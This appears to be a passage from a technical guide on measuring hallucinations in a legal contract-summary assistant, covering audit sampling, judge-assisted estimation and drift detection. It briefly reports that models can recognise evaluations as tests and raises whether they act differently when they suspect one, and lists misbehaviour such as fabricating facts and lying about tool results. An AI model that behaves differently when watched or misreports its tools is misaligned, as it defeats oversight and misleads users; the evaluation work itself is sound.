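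Another advantage of replayed conversations over benchmarks is that models rarely recognise them as tests. When GPT-5.2 classified transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real traffic and 5.1% of the replayed ones. It seems to have recognised the evaluations by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. The evaluations covered coding, mathematics and alignment but not summarisation, so the study doesn't show whether a model summarises a contract more carefully when it suspects a test.

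### Why this says little about long documents

Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments because their system couldn't process them. They also excluded business accounts and traffic from other companies' software. The study therefore left out most of the ways people give a model a 40-page document, although some users may have pasted one into a chat.

None of the 20 categories covers unfaithful summaries either. Three come close:

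- "Fabricated facts" applies when a model presents something as true although its private reasoning indicates that it isn't.
- "Conceals uncertainty" applies when a model presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete.
- "Lying about tools" includes misstating what a tool returned, so it might cover a misreported search result.

An assistant that misreads a schedule and confidently reports 30 days' notice instead of 90 would probably not count under any of them.

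OpenAI's separate hallucination tests don't fill this gap. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI measured factual correctness, using prompts representative of real conversations and a judge that could search the web. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead reports results on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and cautions that the error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use.

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. They were recorded with consent from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would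 behave better.

This is a good result for conversations two years out of date. But Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with agents and tools, which include all three of the categories closest to hallucination. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections with long contexts, which are the kind that would be useful for a contract assistant.

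### Auditing the firm's own summaries

OpenAI needed hundreds of thousands of conversations because even the most common misbehaviour it tracked in GPT-5.4 occurred in about 3 of every 1,000 responses. Hallucinations in summaries are usually much more common, so a firm can learn a lot from 1,000 responses. The difficulty is that lawyers have to read them. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Log every summary with its contract, the request, the detector's score, and the versions of the model and prompt. Include refusals and summaries that the detector didn't flag.
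2. Draw a random sample from the log. Record each item's length and task, and set a minimum number for any group that matters, such as contracts of more than 30 pages.
3. Write the labelling criterion before anyone starts. It should settle whether a true but unsupported remark counts as a hallucination and what to do with a refusal.
4. Have lawyers mark each unsupported sentence without seeing the detector's score. A second lawyer should label some of the same summaries independently.
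5. Choose the threshold on one part of the sample and measure its error rates on the rest, keeping all summaries of one contract in the same part.
6. Repeat the audit at fixed intervals, and whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of contracts changes.

Suppose the assistant hallucinates in 4% of its summaries, and the detector catches 80% of those and flags 10% of the clean ones. For a share *q* measured on *n* summaries, the 95% margin of error is about

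1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*) / *n*).

A random sample of 1,000 summaries then gives these results:

| Quantity | Expected value | Summaries it is measured on | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 4% | 1,000 | 1.2 points |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 960 clean | 1.9 points |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40 hallucinated | 12 points |

The audit measures prevalence fairly well, but the detector could be catching anywhere from 68% to 92% of the errors. Using half of the sample to choose the threshold leaves only 20 hallucinated summaries for measuring the detection rate, with a margin of error of about 18 points. If a fifth of the summaries are of long contracts, the full sample has only about eight hallucinated summaries of long contracts, and the margin of error for those is nearly 30 points.

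To measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, the firm would need about 246 hallucinated summaries, and it would have to label 6,150 summaries to find that many. At an hour per summary, one lawyer would need about seven months to label 1,000 and more than three years to label 6,150.

### Finding more errors with the same number of labels

The lawyers can find errors faster by checking suspicious summaries more often, as long as they still check some of the others. Each hallucination they find then represents several in the full log, as in the earlier spot check of unflagged summaries. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) discusses statistical corrections for labels collected this way, with known selection probabilities.

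Checking 500 flagged summaries and 500 unflagged ones from a log of 10,000 would turn up about 130 hallucinated summaries instead of 40, but it would widen the margin of error for sensitivity from 12 points to about 15. The margin grows because sensitivity depends on how many errors the detector missed. Only four or five of the 500 unflagged summaries would contain one, and each would stand for 17 in the full log.

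A second opinion can help to find the misses. Suppose a judge catches 90% of hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that its mistakes are independent of the detector's. The firm runs it on the whole log and divides 1,000 human checks among three groups:

| Group | Summaries | Hallucinated | Checked | Each one stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 1,280 | 320 | 250 | 5.1 |
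| Flagged only by the judge | 504 | 72 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Flagged by neither | 8,216 | 8 | 450 | 18.3 |

The margin for sensitivity falls to about 7 points, and the margin for prevalence from 1.2 points to about 0.8. The firm doesn't need to trust the judge, because its output only determines where the lawyers look. If the judge and the detector miss the same errors, the estimate remains valid but the margins shrink less. The lawyers still have to check the last group, since it is the only place they could find a kind of error that both programs miss.

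### Correcting many judge labels with a few human ones

The judge's verdicts can also go into the estimate itself. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small labelled sample with a model's predictions on a large unlabelled one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the version for judges:

estimated prevalence = share flagged by the judge in the large sample − (share flagged by the judge − share flagged by people, both in the small sample).

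For example, the judge flags 8.4% of 10,000 summaries. In a separate random sample of 1,000, it flags 84 and the lawyers flag 40, so its rate is 4.4 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 8.4% − 4.4% = 4.0%. Unlike the earlier correction for judge error, this one doesn't require the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't always save labels, though. When hallucinations are rare, even a few false alarms from the judge can add more noise than its verdicts remove. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by weighting the judge's labels according to how well they predict the human labels. The table gives the margin of error for prevalence in this example, with a judge that catches 90% of hallucinations.

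| Judge's false-positive rate | 1,000 human labels alone | With the basic correction | With PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 points | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 1% | 1.2 points | 0.8 points | 0.7 points |

With the weaker judge, the firm would do better to ignore the judge than to use the basic correction. As a rule of thumb, the basic correction helps only if the judge disagrees with the lawyers on fewer summaries than the number that are hallucinated. Even PPI++ is worth only about 500 extra human labels with the weaker judge, compared with more than 1,700 with the better one.

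The small sample has to come from the same traffic as the large one. Suppose the firm took its human labels from a benchmark where half the responses are hallucinated. The judge would miss hallucinations in 5% of the benchmark's responses and wrongly flag another 2.5%, so its hallucination rate there would be 2.5 points too low. Adding those 2.5 points to the judge's 8.4% for the firm's traffic would give 10.9%, which is nearly three times the true rate and further from it than the judge's own figure.

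*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most work on the method also assumes that nobody uses earlier results to choose which items to label. Lawyers also invalidate an ordinary margin of error if they check their running estimate and stop labeling once it looks precise enough. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers a method that allows for stopping this way and uses the judge to choose which items people should label.

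### Building a test set that matches the requests

An audit sample can also become a private benchmark for comparing new models. T-Tech, whose language-model platform serves more than 200 internal applications, built one from about 100,000 monthly requests. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* that many of these requests came from templates in which only a few words changed, so a random sample was full of near-duplicates. Methods designed to increase variety picked too many requests from unusual applications.

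To address this, the team grouped requests by template and gave each group a share of the benchmark proportional to the square root of its size. The first column of results below measures how much the selected requests differ from one another. The second measures how far their mix of applications is from that of real traffic, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Sampling method | Variety of requests | Distance from the real mix |
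|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.653 | 0.001 |
| Most varied requests first | 0.944 | 0.683 |
| By template | 0.953 | 0.281 |

This is a sensible compromise for comparing models, but the benchmark's raw error rate differs from the error rate in real traffic. Suppose one template produces 10,000 requests, with errors in 2% of responses, and another produces 100, with errors in 12%. The overall error rate is 2.1%. The benchmark would have ten requests from the first template for each one from the second, so its error rate would be 2.9%. Weighting the templates by their real sizes would fix most of the difference. But the team also picked the most varied requests within each template, and weights can't fully correct for that.

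Tsymboi and colleagues also found that one judging method didn't suit every task. With a single method, the judge's agreement with experts, measured by kappa, was 0.62. Using reference answers for tasks such as classification, and checklists for open-ended ones, raised the average to 0.85. For summarisation, the best method reached only 0.68. These judges compared the overall quality of responses, so the figures don't measure how well they would spot an unsupported sentence.

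### Detecting change in traffic that nobody may read

Some companies can't let their staff read customers' requests at all. Microsoft's system for this situation, ProxyDrift, uses a language model inside the protected environment to describe each request on 21 scales, such as its purpose, subject, formality and length. Only the descriptions leave that environment. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, compare the descriptions of real requests with those of a test set. On each scale, the match is

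score = 1 − (distance from real traffic / average distance after random shuffling),

with negative values counted as 0. A weighted average over the scales gives the overall score.

A test set for Excel file creation that Microsoft's staff wrote by hand scored 0.284. The researchers then had a language model write about 1,000 requests to match the descriptions of a week's traffic, and this set scored 0.917. The product's average accuracy rating fell from 4.29 out of 5 on the old set to 3.71 on the new one. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old set had inflated the ratings. That is plausible, although machine-written requests might also be harder for reasons unrelated to real use.

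ProxyDrift describes requests but not the documents that come with them or the responses, and the researchers leave both for future work. A test set could therefore match the traffic on all 21 scales and still contain two-page letters instead of 40-page contracts. A contract firm could add its own descriptions, such as page count, number of schedules and whether the file is a scan. If these changed, the firm would have good reason to audit again, but Leong's experiment showed that a change in the texts doesn't mean the detector has got worse.

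Privacy rules can also distort an audit. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve models, and Williams and colleagues note that their estimates best represent that filtered traffic. If the clients who refuse to let anyone review their summaries also have a law firm's most complicated contracts, the audit will probably make the assistant look better than it is. The firm should at least record how many summaries it had to exclude and how long their contracts were.

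### Before launch

A firm replacing an older assistant can copy OpenAI's method and replay logged requests with the new one. It should use the production prompt and search system, and the contracts as they stood at the time, because most of OpenAI's largest errors came from differences of this kind. For agents, a second model can simulate tools that are unsafe to use in tests. When OpenAI gave that model the original conversation, the code as it was then, records of past tool results and read-only access to outside services, GPT-5.4 could no longer tell simulated work from real work. It picked the simulated version as the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without that information.

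A firm with no earlier assistant can collect requests from the people who will use the system, run the assistant on a random selection of past contracts, and have lawyers check every summary in a small pilot. If 100 summaries contain no hallucinations, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

If 4% of summaries contain errors, a pilot of about 207 would supply 199 clean ones, enough to set a conformal threshold that flags at most 5% of clean summaries on average. Limiting misses in the same way would take a pilot of nearly 5,000. The firm can therefore launch with a limit on false alarms based on its own contracts, but it will know very little about how many errors the detector misses. Until the audits have found enough errors to measure the miss rate, lawyers should treat an unflagged summary as unchecked.
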